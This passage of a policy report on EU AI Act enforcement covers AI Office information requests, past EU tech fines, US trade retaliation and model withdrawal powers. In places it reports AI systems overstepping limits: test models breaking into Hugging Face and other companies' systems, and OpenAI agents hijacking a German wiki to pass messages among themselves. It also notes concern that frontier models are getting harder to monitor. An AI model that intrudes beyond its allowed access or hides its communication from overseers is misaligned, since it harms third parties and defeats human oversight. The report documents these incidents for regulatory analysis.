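| Model evaluations | Dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards | They need time, access and rare expertise |
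| Press and outside researchers | Missing summaries, leaks, incidents with victims | Coverage is a matter of luck |

The AI Office opened three reporting channels around the time its powers began. Under Article 85, anyone can complain about a suspected breach in the area the office alone oversees. Whistleblowers who work with AI providers have a separate confidential channel. Companies that build on the models have one too.

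A missing summary hardly needs any of these, since journalists and researchers already look for them. The chance of discovery is close to 100%.

Copyright breaches are harder to discover. A publisher can see from its server logs that a company's crawler ignored its notice, but it can't tell whether the company then trained a model on the pages. The training-data summary might give some indication, but the companies have so far left out the list of websites.

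A weak risk assessment may leave no outward sign. If a company tests too little for dangerous cyber capabilities and nothing goes wrong, there is no victim to complain and no incident to report. The evidence is in test logs, internal messages and the memories of a few employees. The whistleblower tool is probably the easiest way to get this evidence, but in a small safety team the employer may guess who spoke up, even if the channel is confidential. According to McNeil, the office can also interview staff once it has opened an investigation.

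An evaluation can show that a released model has weak safeguards, but the office would also need internal documents to establish whether the company knew this before release, which matters for intent and negligence. The office is unlikely to evaluate every important model, because its safety unit has about 40 people and companies release new models every few months.

The office therefore relies heavily on companies' own reports to learn what happens inside them. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing carried out break-ins. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's case from a company blog, but Commission officials said both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, 2026).

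If the officials are right, reporting worked better than Benifei supposed. Still, DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that most of what outsiders know about the OpenAI incident came from OpenAI. OpenAI may have had little choice but to disclose it, because the victim, the model-hosting platform Hugging Face, had detected the intrusion independently. Companies can more easily stay silent about an incident that no outsider notices.

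Companies can also report late. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it to pass messages to each other. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier would not say when the company had filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He did say that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that duty, or whether the Commission is enforcing it, unless they know the filing date.

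Companies may not have to report incidents that happen during testing. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the case probably falls outside the reporting duty because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. If so, the Commission relies on companies to report some of the most alarming failures voluntarily. But the exemption is a much weaker defence for a model already on sale, and DIGITAL SME notes that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe whose provider must report serious incidents.

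### The first formal requests

The AI Office can also look for breaches by questioning many companies at once. It first did so on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers. According to Mätzler, the office assumed in its questions that providers had used the grace year to check whether their models were covered, draft their documentation and appoint an EU representative. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties under Article 55.

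Virkkunen described the requests in an interview with Euractiv two days later. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain:

- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, especially against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

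These questions concern the breaches that outsiders are least likely to discover. The office can later check a company's answer against an evaluation, a leak or a whistleblower's account, though the answer alone does not prove that the company does what it describes. A company that falsely claims to have a safeguard commits a new breach, which may be easier to prove than the original one.

The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with the copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, it contacted developers that had not published a training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. A company with no summary therefore seems to have a high chance of receiving at least a formal letter.

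The Commission has not published a list of the recipients of its requests. In August, Virkkunen would not name any, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately tell Euractiv whether they had received one. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that in October she named OpenAI and Anthropic and mentioned several Chinese companies without identifying them. The companies' replies are not public either, so outsiders cannot judge how candid they were.

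This secrecy weakens deterrence. A company that has received a request knows that the office is watching it, but its competitors may not know what the office asked or whether it accepted the answer. The office has good reason to keep answers confidential early in an investigation, since they can contain trade secrets and security details. Publishing only a list of the companies that received requests would reveal much less, though it could suggest wrongdoing where the office was only making routine checks.

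### What has followed

By 6 December 2026, four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not publicly announced any formal proceedings or fines against a model provider. The cases closest to formal proceedings concern OpenAI and Anthropic.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies over the summer's break-ins. It is unclear whether this involved new requests from the office or the letters from August. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) dates the requests about the incidents to October. But according to Bot Mutiny, when Virkkunen described the requests in Dublin that month, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, which were the subjects of the August questions.

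In November, the Commission asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to a Rapporteur article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

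On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission had therefore not yet used its power to demand access to either company's models in these cases.

Christoph notes that the Commission opened its first proceedings under the Digital Services Act, against X, within months of the duties taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. If the Commission follows the same pattern with AI models, it might open several investigations in 2027 before it fines any company.

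A case over the break-ins would also face a legal obstacle, because the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts doubt that the Act covers this. The Commission could cite its guidelines, under which the duty to assess risks begins before release. Its case would be stronger for models that the company later sold in the EU than for models it never released. But a court might disagree, and the Commission may hesitate to bring a first case that it could lose.

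OpenAI and Anthropic may also have attracted attention mainly because their incidents became famous. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*), but the reports of planned proceedings mention only OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's incident came to light later, so the office may be at an earlier stage with it. Google may also have received a request that has not been made public.

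Missing summaries are a simpler test of whether the office acts on what it knows. By early December the Commission had announced no proceedings over any of the models on the AI Accountability Lab's list. Four months is too short to conclude that the office will never fine anyone for a missing summary. So far, companies without one have been likely to receive questions, but none is publicly known to have faced anything worse.

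### Dialogue before penalties

The European Commission does not regard the absence of fines as a failure. It says on its enforcement page that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because the AI Office will continue its technical compliance dialogues and may intensify them.

Virkkunen explained that not every provider received the questions about security in the August requests because the office had already been in close dialogue with some of them. A company can therefore avoid a formal request, at least for a time, by talking to the office voluntarily. Companies outside the Code of Practice can expect closer scrutiny. Meta is the obvious candidate, although the Commission has not said whether it has questioned Meta more closely than the signatories.

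In an open letter in November 2026, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, together with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, called on EU leaders to ensure that the rules are fully enforced. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also object that the most demanding duties rely on companies' descriptions of their own work, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results, according to Uuk's summary.

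These are separate complaints. To penalise a false claim, the office must be able to check it and be willing to impose a fine. The letter's demand for verification is probably more urgent for the safety duties, because the companies hold almost all the evidence.

The argument for dialogue is that it can change a company's conduct sooner than a penalty can. The Commission presents the talks as a way to assess compliance and clarify providers' questions about their duties. Christoph, though worried about the office's credibility, thinks early binding commitments could produce real results "without years of litigation". This is plausible for the safety duties. A company persuaded in a meeting to run a missing test might run it within weeks, whereas a formal case gives its lawyers a reason to defend the old testing, and the model may be obsolete before a court rules. Talks also suit an office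 with few staff, if most companies are willing to cooperate.

The results so far only partly support the case for dialogue. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily reported their incidents, but the office still had to demand more information, and some other developers had ignored its informal questions about copyright. Several Chinese companies published summaries only after the August requests went out. The prospect of formal action probably made the talks more productive, even though the office had fined no one.

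Dialogue can bring a company into compliance without deterring others from breaking the rules. A company that expects the AI Office to raise any problem informally and allow time to fix it can put off complying until the office gets in touch. A company that has hidden a weak risk assessment has even less reason to act early, because the office may never find out. To remove this advantage, the Commission would sometimes have to fine companies for breaches they had already corrected. The Act allows this for conduct since August 2026, but it would fit awkwardly with a policy of rewarding cooperation. Companies might also share less in later talks, and the office depends on that information. Pressure from the US government could make the Commission even more reluctant to fine American companies.

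## Earlier EU fines on technology companies and the American response

The Commission has not yet fined a model provider, so the best evidence of how it might use Article 101 comes from fines under older laws. Over the past decade, the Commission and national privacy regulators have imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies, most of them American. These cases show how close fines tend to come to the legal maximum, how long a case takes, and sometimes what the company did next.

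### The main cases

The most recent large fine came on 23 July 2026, ten days before the AI Act's model rules became enforceable, when the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). According to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (European Commission, 2026), €460 million was for displaying Google's own shopping, hotel, transport and sports services more prominently in search results than competitors' services. The other €430 million was for preventing app developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers outside the Google Play store. The Commission had opened both cases in March 2024 and told Google its preliminary view a year later.

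Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* notes that these were Google's first penalties under the DMA and the third against any company. In April 2025 the Commission had fined Apple €500 million for similar restrictions on app developers and, on the same day, Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or accept personalised advertising. Both cases took 13 months.

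Fines under the EU's general competition rules have been larger. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own advertising exchange, AdX. Google also runs the server that publishers use to sell advertising space, and Google gave AdX advance notice of the best competing bid, according to Dawn's *EU hits Google with 2.95bn euro fine despite Trump threats* (2025). The Commission found that the conduct had gone on since at least 2014.

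National regulators imposed the two largest fines under the GDPR. Luxembourg's regulator fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 over targeted advertising, and Ireland's fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States.

The table compares each fine with the group's worldwide turnover in the year before the decision, converted into euros at approximate average exchange rates. For the latest Google fine, it uses Alphabet's 2025 revenue of $403 billion (about €355 billion), as reported in *EU strikes Google with $1 billion fine in major crackdown* (McNeil, 2026). Fines are capped at 10% of turnover in antitrust and DMA cases, 6% under the DSA and 4% under the GDPR.

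| Case | Law | Opened | Decided | Fine | Share of turnover | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, price comparison | Antitrust | 2010 | 2017 | €2.42 billion | 3.0% | 30% |
| Google, Android | Antitrust | 2015 | 2018 | €4.34 billion | 4.4% | 44% |
| Amazon, advertising | GDPR | 2018 | 2021 | €746 million | 0.2% | 6% |
| Meta, data transfers | GDPR | 2020 | 2023 | €1.2 billion | 1.1% | 27% |
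| Apple, App Store | DMA | 2024 | 2025 | €500 million | 0.14% | 1.4% |
| Meta, personalised ads | DMA | 2024 | 2025 | €200 million | 0.13% | 1.3% |
| Google, advertising technology | Antitrust | 2021 | 2025 | €2.95 billion | 0.9% | 9% |
| X, checkmarks, ads and data access | DSA | 2023 | 2025 | €120 million | Not public | Not public |
| Google, Search and Play | DMA | 2024 | 2026 | €890 million | 0.25% | 2.5% |

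X is privately held and does not publish its revenue. A fine of €120 million would equal the 6% cap for a company with a turnover of €2 billion, but only a tenth of the cap for one with €20 billion.

These fines are among the largest on record, and regulators usually impose smaller ones. In 2025 Luxembourg's privacy regulator imposed six fines, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000, according to CMS's *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026). The regulator's fine on Amazon was more than 4,000 times the largest of these six.

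### Why the shares differ so much

In every case where the fine's share of the cap is known, it was less than half. The three DMA fines were less than 3% of the cap. Google's €890 million fine was slightly less than one day of Alphabet's worldwide sales.

The Android fine of 2018, at 4.4% of the company's turnover, is the main exception to this restraint. A 3% cap like the AI Act's would have limited it to about €2.9 billion. The Commission has therefore been willing to go above 3% at least once, in a long-running antitrust case with a great deal of money at stake.

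Much of the difference between the antitrust and DMA fines comes from duration. Under its antitrust guidelines, the Commission starts from a share of the company's sales in the affected market, up to 30%, and multiplies it by the number of years the breach lasted. The advertising fine covered about 11 years, which works out to roughly €270 million a year. The DMA's rules had applied to Google for about 28 months by July 2026, so each of the two DMA fines comes to between €180 million and €200 million a year. The advertising fine was more than six times the larger DMA fine in total, but only about 1.4 times as large per year.

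The first AI Act fines will probably be small for the same reason, since the Commission can hardly count conduct from before August 2026. A fine of €200 million to €270 million on a company of Alphabet's size for a one-year breach would be about 2% of the AI Act's cap. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the same shares of turnover would be about €23 million to €30 million. These figures are only a rough guide, because the Commission has published no method for calculating fines on model providers and could treat a dangerous model as more serious than a biased search page.

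Critics have long argued that such sums do not deter. The European Publishers Council, which had complained about Google's advertising business, said in 2025 that without strong enforcement Google would write the fine off as "a cost of business". The council had an interest in a harsher remedy, but its claim has some support. Alphabet had just reported a quarterly profit of $28.2 billion, so the fine equalled about 11 days of profit for conduct that had lasted more than a decade.

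That comparison is inconclusive because the relevant figure is the gain from the breach, and a company can earn most of its profit lawfully. Nobody outside Google knows how much it gained from favouring AdX.

### What the companies changed

Google began to change its conduct before the European Commission fined it in July 2026. It had started testing a new way of presenting its shopping, hotel and flight services, which the Commission called "substantial progress towards compliance", and had rolled out new terms for app developers. The changes seem to have hurt its business. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, complained that the company was having to remove real-time search features, such as instant hotel prices, and dismantle safety protections on Google Play. Walker had good reason to exaggerate, but a company would probably not make such changes if the worst it expected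 was a fine worth a day's sales.

The periodic penalty payments that could follow the €890 million fine were probably a greater threat than the fine itself. If Google did not comply within 60 days, the Commission could impose payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, which for Alphabet is almost €49 million a day. At that rate, the payments would exceed the fine in less than three weeks.

Apple and Meta also made concessions after their fines, under the same kind of threat. Apple rewrote its terms for European app developers in June 2025, as its 60 days ran out. In December 2025, Meta agreed to offer European users a version of its services with less personalised advertising.

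The Amazon case supports the same conclusion. Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, ordered Amazon to change how it handled personal data and set a penalty of €746,000 for each day of non-compliance, according to Secure Privacy's *Amazon's €746M GDPR fine annulled in 2026, but legitimate interest still lost*. Amazon fought the fine for years, but it had carried out the order by the final hearing in March 2026, according to the CNPD (2026). The CNPD presents this as proof that its action worked. Amazon's compliance does show that the order had some effect, but because the fine, the order and the daily penalty came in a single decision, nobody can say how much each contributed.

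Article 101 of the AI Act probably does not allow such daily penalties against model providers. If companies in the DMA and GDPR cases changed their conduct mainly because of daily penalties, a fine under the AI Act may achieve less than those cases suggest.

Investigation alone did not bring X into compliance. In July 2024 the Commission told X that its checkmarks, advertising register and treatment of researchers appeared to break the DSA, and in December 2025 it still found breaches on all three points. The DSA also allows daily penalties, but the Commission had not yet ordered X to change anything. X's owner, Elon Musk, also opposed the law on principle.

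A fine may also stop one practice without changing how a company approaches the wider problem. In 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service in search results. In 2026 it fined Google again for favouring its own services, including shopping. The cases differ in that Google had changed its shopping results in between, and the DMA bans self-preferencing outright for the largest platforms, whereas in 2017 the Commission had to show that Google had abused a dominant position. Still, the Commission took recurrence into account when it set the 2026 fines, and a company that had been thoroughly deterred would probably have stopped favouring its own services in all its search services well before then.

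Meta's €1.2 billion privacy fine changed even less. The Irish regulator also ordered Meta to stop sending European users' data to the United States, but the EU and the US adopted a new legal basis for such transfers before the deadline, so Meta could carry on much as before.

Christoph thinks the early DSA cases changed companies' behaviour before there were any fines, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality reconsidered when they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. Christoph offers no measurements, but the claim fits what Google did under the DMA. If it is right, it is encouraging for the AI Office, which has so far only sent requests. X's conduct is a reason for caution, though. A company's reaction seems to depend on whether it wants a working relationship with the Commission, and model providers also differ in whether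 they want one.

### How the fines fare in court

In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for practices that included requiring Android phone makers to install its search engine and browser. The General Court reduced the fine by about 5%, to €4.1 billion, in 2022, and the Court of Justice rejected Google's last appeal in July 2026. The appeals took almost eight years (Hallam, 2026, *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines*), and the fine became final 11 years after the case opened.

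Google lost, but the delay made the fine matter less. It was 4.4% of Alphabet's annual turnover when the Commission imposed it and about 1.2% when it became final, because turnover grew to more than three and a half times its 2017 level while the courts considered the case. OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing much faster than Alphabet did, so a similar delay would shrink a fine even more relative to their turnover.

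On 12 March 2026, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled Amazon's €746 million fine, nearly five years after the CNPD had imposed it and eight years after the investigation began. But the court agreed that Amazon had not informed users properly and could not justify its targeted advertising by relying on "legitimate interests", one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data without consent.

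PPC Land's *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator* (2026) reports that the court annulled the fine because the regulator, the CNPD, had skipped two analyses that EU case law requires before a penalty. One was whether Amazon had acted intentionally or negligently, which regulators must establish before they can impose a GDPR fine. The CNPD lost partly because of a requirement that the Court of Justice spelled out only in December 2023, more than two years after the CNPD's decision. It must now assess Amazon's negligence and could fine the company again.

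The Commission can easily avoid this mistake under the AI Act, because Article 101 explicitly requires intent or negligence for a fine. But a regulator applying a new law still has to guess how the courts will interpret it, and it can lose the fine even after proving a breach and bringing the company into compliance. The AI Act leaves more open to interpretation than the GDPR did, including whose turnover counts and what "effective" risk mitigation means.

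The Commission has also lost large cases. In 2024 the General Court annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over its advertising contracts with websites. A model provider's lawyers can therefore reasonably advise it to appeal a fine, particularly one of the first under the Act.

### The American response

The US government regards many of these fines as an attack on American companies. It has answered most of the recent ones with threats under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law allows the president to impose tariffs and other sanctions on countries whose trade practices the US finds "unjustifiable," "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

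The threats began to affect the Commission's timetable in September 2025. Days before the €2.95 billion fine, news emerged that the EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, had put it on hold, apparently for fear of retaliation. The EU was then waiting for the US to lower its tariffs on European cars, as promised in a July trade deal. The Commission announced the fine that Friday anyway. President Trump threatened a trade investigation the same day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Threatens Trade Actions After EU Fines Google Over Ads* (2025).

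After the fine on X in December, the US widened its threats from tariffs on goods to restrictions on services. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the July trade deal contained language against discrimination towards American digital companies (Bloomberg Law, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025). A week later, Greer's office threatened to use "every tool at its disposal", which Fortune (2025) interpreted as including fees on European services such as Spotify and DHL. The office also named Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. Mistral is the leading European developer of general-purpose models, so the US has already identified an AI company it could target in response to a fine on an American one.

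In April 2026 Greer said the US was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF, a US think tank, was already planning for those talks to fail. In June, the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in *EU-Kommissarin Virkkunen soll Digital-Dialog mit USA führen* (2026) that Henna Virkkunen would be responsible for involving Washington in a dialogue about EU digital cases against American companies. Virkkunen also speaks for the Commission on the AI Office's requests to model providers, so she would have to defend any action against OpenAI or Anthropic to the American government.

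Despite the talks, 25 American lawmakers called for a trade investigation in July 2026, before the Commission had announced its DMA fines on Google. The day after the announcement, Trump said the US would open one immediately, that the penalties "will be entirely reversed", and that a substantial tariff would follow. Greer said the fines undermined dialogue and put the stability of transatlantic trade at risk. The Commission replied that it welcomed talks but would preserve its regulatory "autonomy" (Corlin and Ruffino, 2026, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*).

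Only the Commission or the EU courts can cancel an EU fine, and an American tariff on European goods does not reduce what Google owes. Retaliation protects a company only if it makes the Commission less willing to fine, or more willing to settle for a small amount. Google seems to appreciate the American administration's support, since its spokesperson José Castañeda thanked it for its "engagement" after the July fine.

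### Whether the pressure works

The Commission has good financial reason to hesitate. European companies sell roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so one extra percentage point of tariff on all those goods would mean about €5 billion a year in duties, several times the July fine. Carmakers and farmers who had nothing to do with Google's conduct would bear part of that.

So far, however, the US has threatened more than it has carried out. According to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*, a new investigation into EU technology fines would take months, although Trump could revive a dormant investigation into European digital services taxes. TrendForce's *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026) reported that the formal steps were still pending three days after Trump's announcement.

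The US imposed new tariffs in July, the day after the Google fine. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, they concern goods made with forced labour, cover dozens of countries and replaced an expiring 10% tariff. In November, the US proposed a 15% tariff on the EU, citing excess manufacturing capacity. That rate matches the ceiling in the 2025 trade deal, and the US will not hold a hearing on it until January 2027, according to *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026). The stated reasons may not be the real ones. But Washington was also pursuing tariffs against countries that had fined no American technology company, so the EU probably could not have avoided them by not fining Google.

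The Commission fined Google in September 2025, X in December 2025 and Google again in July 2026, each time after warnings from Washington. These fines are reasonably strong evidence that American pressure does not give companies immunity, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect, because outsiders do not see which fines the Commission dropped, postponed or reduced. The delay of a few days in September 2025 became public only through a leak.

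The low DMA fines could reflect such restraint. All of them came after Trump returned to office, and all were under 3% of the cap. Ribera called the July decisions "decisive yet balanced", and Axios saw an "off-ramp" in the Commission's praise for Google's progress. But the short duration of the breaches explains most of the gap between these fines and the advertising fine. The Android fine, the largest of all, also came while Trump was president. The Commission may prefer to start with low fines under a new law, in which case model providers could expect low initial fines under the AI Act.

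Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, has warned that Washington could treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American commercial interests. In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi quotes him comparing this possible response to the reaction to the Digital Markets Act. The risk is real because the companies most likely to face an enforcement case over safety are American.

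The AI Act may, however, be somewhat easier to defend than the DMA. The Commission has sent requests to developers in the United States, Europe and Asia, so a charge of discrimination would be harder to sustain. The American government also has its own concerns about powerful models, and restricted a model based on Anthropic's Mythos because of its cyber capabilities. That would make it awkward for Washington to call a European fine for poor cybersecurity testing extortion. The same would not be true of a fine over copyright or a missing training-data summary, which would look much more like the earlier disputes about business conduct.

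### How far the comparison carries to AI models

The earlier cases are a better guide to the transparency and copyright duties than to the safety duties. Anyone can see how Google arranges its search results, and X's inadequate advertising register was as visible as a missing training-data summary would be. A weak risk assessment leaves far less public evidence, and the Commission has never decided a comparable case.

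Christoph notes that the officials who enforced the DSA also had a larger team than the AI Office has and could draw on years of competition work. Their pace is therefore more likely to be the fastest an AI case could go than the typical pace. If the Commission opened proceedings against a model provider in January 2027 and took as long as it did with Apple, it would decide in February 2028. At the pace of the latest Google cases, it would decide in May 2029, and at the pace of the advertising case, in early 2031.

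Delay does more damage in AI than in search or app stores. Google's search engine was still in use when the Commission finished its investigation, so an order to change it was still useful. By 2029 the AI model under investigation would probably be several generations out of date, and the Commission could no longer make it safer. It could influence the company only through the fine and the effect of its findings on newer models.

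Google and Meta have been through many EU cases and can estimate fairly well what one costs. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less experience with large EU fines and might overestimate the danger at first, which would help deterrence for a while. After the first AI Act fine, every provider will have a figure to plan with. If the Commission again sets the fine at 1% or 2% of the cap, it could weaken the current threat.

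For some companies, the older laws may remain a more serious threat than the AI Act, even for their AI products. The Commission is already discussing with Google how the DMA decision applies to AI Overviews and AI Mode, the search features that answer questions with generated text. Google risks a fine of up to 10% of turnover, plus daily penalties, if it favours its own services in those answers, but at most 3% under the AI Act if it fails to assess the systemic risks of the Gemini model that generates them.

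## Withdrawal orders and other costs beyond the fine

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to take a model off the EU market. For a company that earns most of its money from AI models, a few months without European sales could cost more than the largest possible fine.

### What the Commission can request

The Commission's own website has the current wording on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* page. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request a provider to:

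- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, the training-data summary and the appointment of an EU representative;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The first item omits Article 55, which contains the safety duties. The Commission can therefore immediately ask a company to publish a missing summary, but it must evaluate a model before asking for better safeguards. It would not, however, need an evaluation to fine Tarn, the imaginary company that never tested its model for cyberattacks.

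The third item has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission needs less evidence to request a withdrawal than a safeguard. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because a withdrawal is not "necessary" if a milder measure would work.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also aims to get back or disable what customers already have. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, the two have much the same effect, because the company can do either by blocking access from the EU. A restriction could be milder. For example, the Commission might ask Tarn to accept no new customers, or to offer the model only to vetted security firms.

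A company that ignores a request under Article 93 can be fined only up to the usual 3% cap, and the Commission probably cannot add daily penalties. Suppose Tarn, with a turnover of €40 billion, earns €8 billion a year in the EU and refuses to withdraw its model. The Commission could fine it up to €1.2 billion, but would need a new decision to fine it again. On those figures alone, Tarn might be better off continuing to sell the model.

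Few companies would try this. Business customers would hesitate to build on a model that the Commission wanted off the market, and the cloud companies that resell it would probably drop it. Some providers rely heavily on resellers. 龙 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* that 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon and Google.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can try to avoid these measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. Tarn might promise to test every new model for cyberattack capabilities and let outside evaluators check the results. If the Commission made the promise binding and ended the case, Tarn would avoid both the fine and a formal finding, which could help it with customers and in court. The commitments must address a systemic risk, so a company cannot settle a case about a missing summary this way.

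The Commission has not announced any withdrawal, but when asked in September 2026 about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

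### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings. These may include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs a "prima facie" finding of an infringement, meaning evidence that points to a breach at first look. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

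The article sets no time limit for such an order and does not require the Commission to hear the company first. However, a recital printed beside Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, including at least ten working days to respond. Authorities can skip this response period in urgent cases.

The Commission has long had a similar power in competition law but has rarely used it. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* counts two uses since 2004. The second concerned Meta, which had shut rival AI assistants out of WhatsApp. According to Steptoe, a law firm, the Commission opened its investigation in December 2025, sent formal objections in February and, on 9 June 2026, ordered Meta to restore access. Meta had let competitors back in by March, but for a fee that the Commission thought would exclude them just as effectively.

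Six months would be too slow for a dangerous model, which could do its damage within weeks and be replaced by a successor before the six months were up. The Commission could probably act faster under the AI Act. In competition cases it must show a risk of serious and irreparable harm, whereas under the Act's implementing regulation it must show only a risk of serious damage and doesn't have to issue formal objections first.

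The legal basis is weaker, however. The European Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which authorise detailed rules for evaluations and fining procedures. Neither the regulation's recitals nor Article 93 mentions interim orders. A company could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the legislators had not granted. The Commission would reply that it can already request a withdrawal under Article 93 and that the regulation only lets it do so sooner, but a request is not an order. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company for ignoring an interim order, since Article 101 does not list that conduct.

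The first company to receive a withdrawal order would have strong reason to challenge it in court, but it would lose sales while the case was pending unless the court suspended the order.

### Three months without European sales

Suppose 20% of Tarn's turnover, or €8 billion a year, comes from the EU. The true share varies between companies. Losing all EU sales for three months would cost Tarn €2 billion, or 5% of its annual turnover, compared with a maximum fine of 3%.

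The time it takes for lost sales to equal the cap depends only on the EU's share of turnover:

days = 365 × 3% ÷ EU share

| EU share of turnover | Lost sales in three months | Amount for Tarn | Days until losses equal the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% of annual turnover | €1 billion | 110 |
| 20% | 5% | €2 billion | 55 |
| 33% | 8.3% | €3.3 billion | 33 |

A quarter's lost sales exceed the cap whenever the EU share is above 12%.

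The result also depends heavily on growth, as Anthropic's figures show. Its revenue in 2025 was nearly $4.6 billion, so if the cap is based on revenue in the year before the decision, a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $138 million. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $17.0 billion. If 20% of that came from the EU, a quarter without EU sales would cost Anthropic $3.4 billion in revenue, about 25 times the maximum fine.

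A fine imposed in 2027 would have a much higher cap. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). If its fourth quarter only matches its third, its turnover for the year will be about $50 billion and the cap will be about $1.5 billion. At the third-quarter rate, lost EU sales would reach that amount in about 41 days.

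The 20% share may be too high or too low for Anthropic. 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports that about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States. The EU's share must have been smaller, since Anthropic also sells in Britain and Asia.

These calculations overstate the damage in two ways. First, they measure lost sales rather than lost profit. If Tarn saved 50 cents in costs for every euro of sales it lost, three months off the market would reduce its profit by €1 billion, slightly less than the maximum fine. A company short of computing power could also use the freed capacity to serve customers elsewhere or to rent less. Anthropic, for example, spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter, some of which it might have been able to avoid. Second, the Commission would withdraw only the model, so Tarn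 could move European customers to an older one and keep much of the revenue.

On the other hand, some customers might never come back. Three months is long enough for a business to switch to a competitor and rewrite its software, and Tarn would keep losing those sales after the Commission let it return.

Google, by contrast, might well lose less from a temporary withdrawal of Gemini from the EU than from the maximum fine. Alphabet's cap is about €10.7 billion because it is based on the whole group's revenue, including advertising, and Google could keep selling search advertising in the EU while Gemini was withdrawn. Withdrawal is a much greater threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell little besides their AI models.

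### Whether the power is usable

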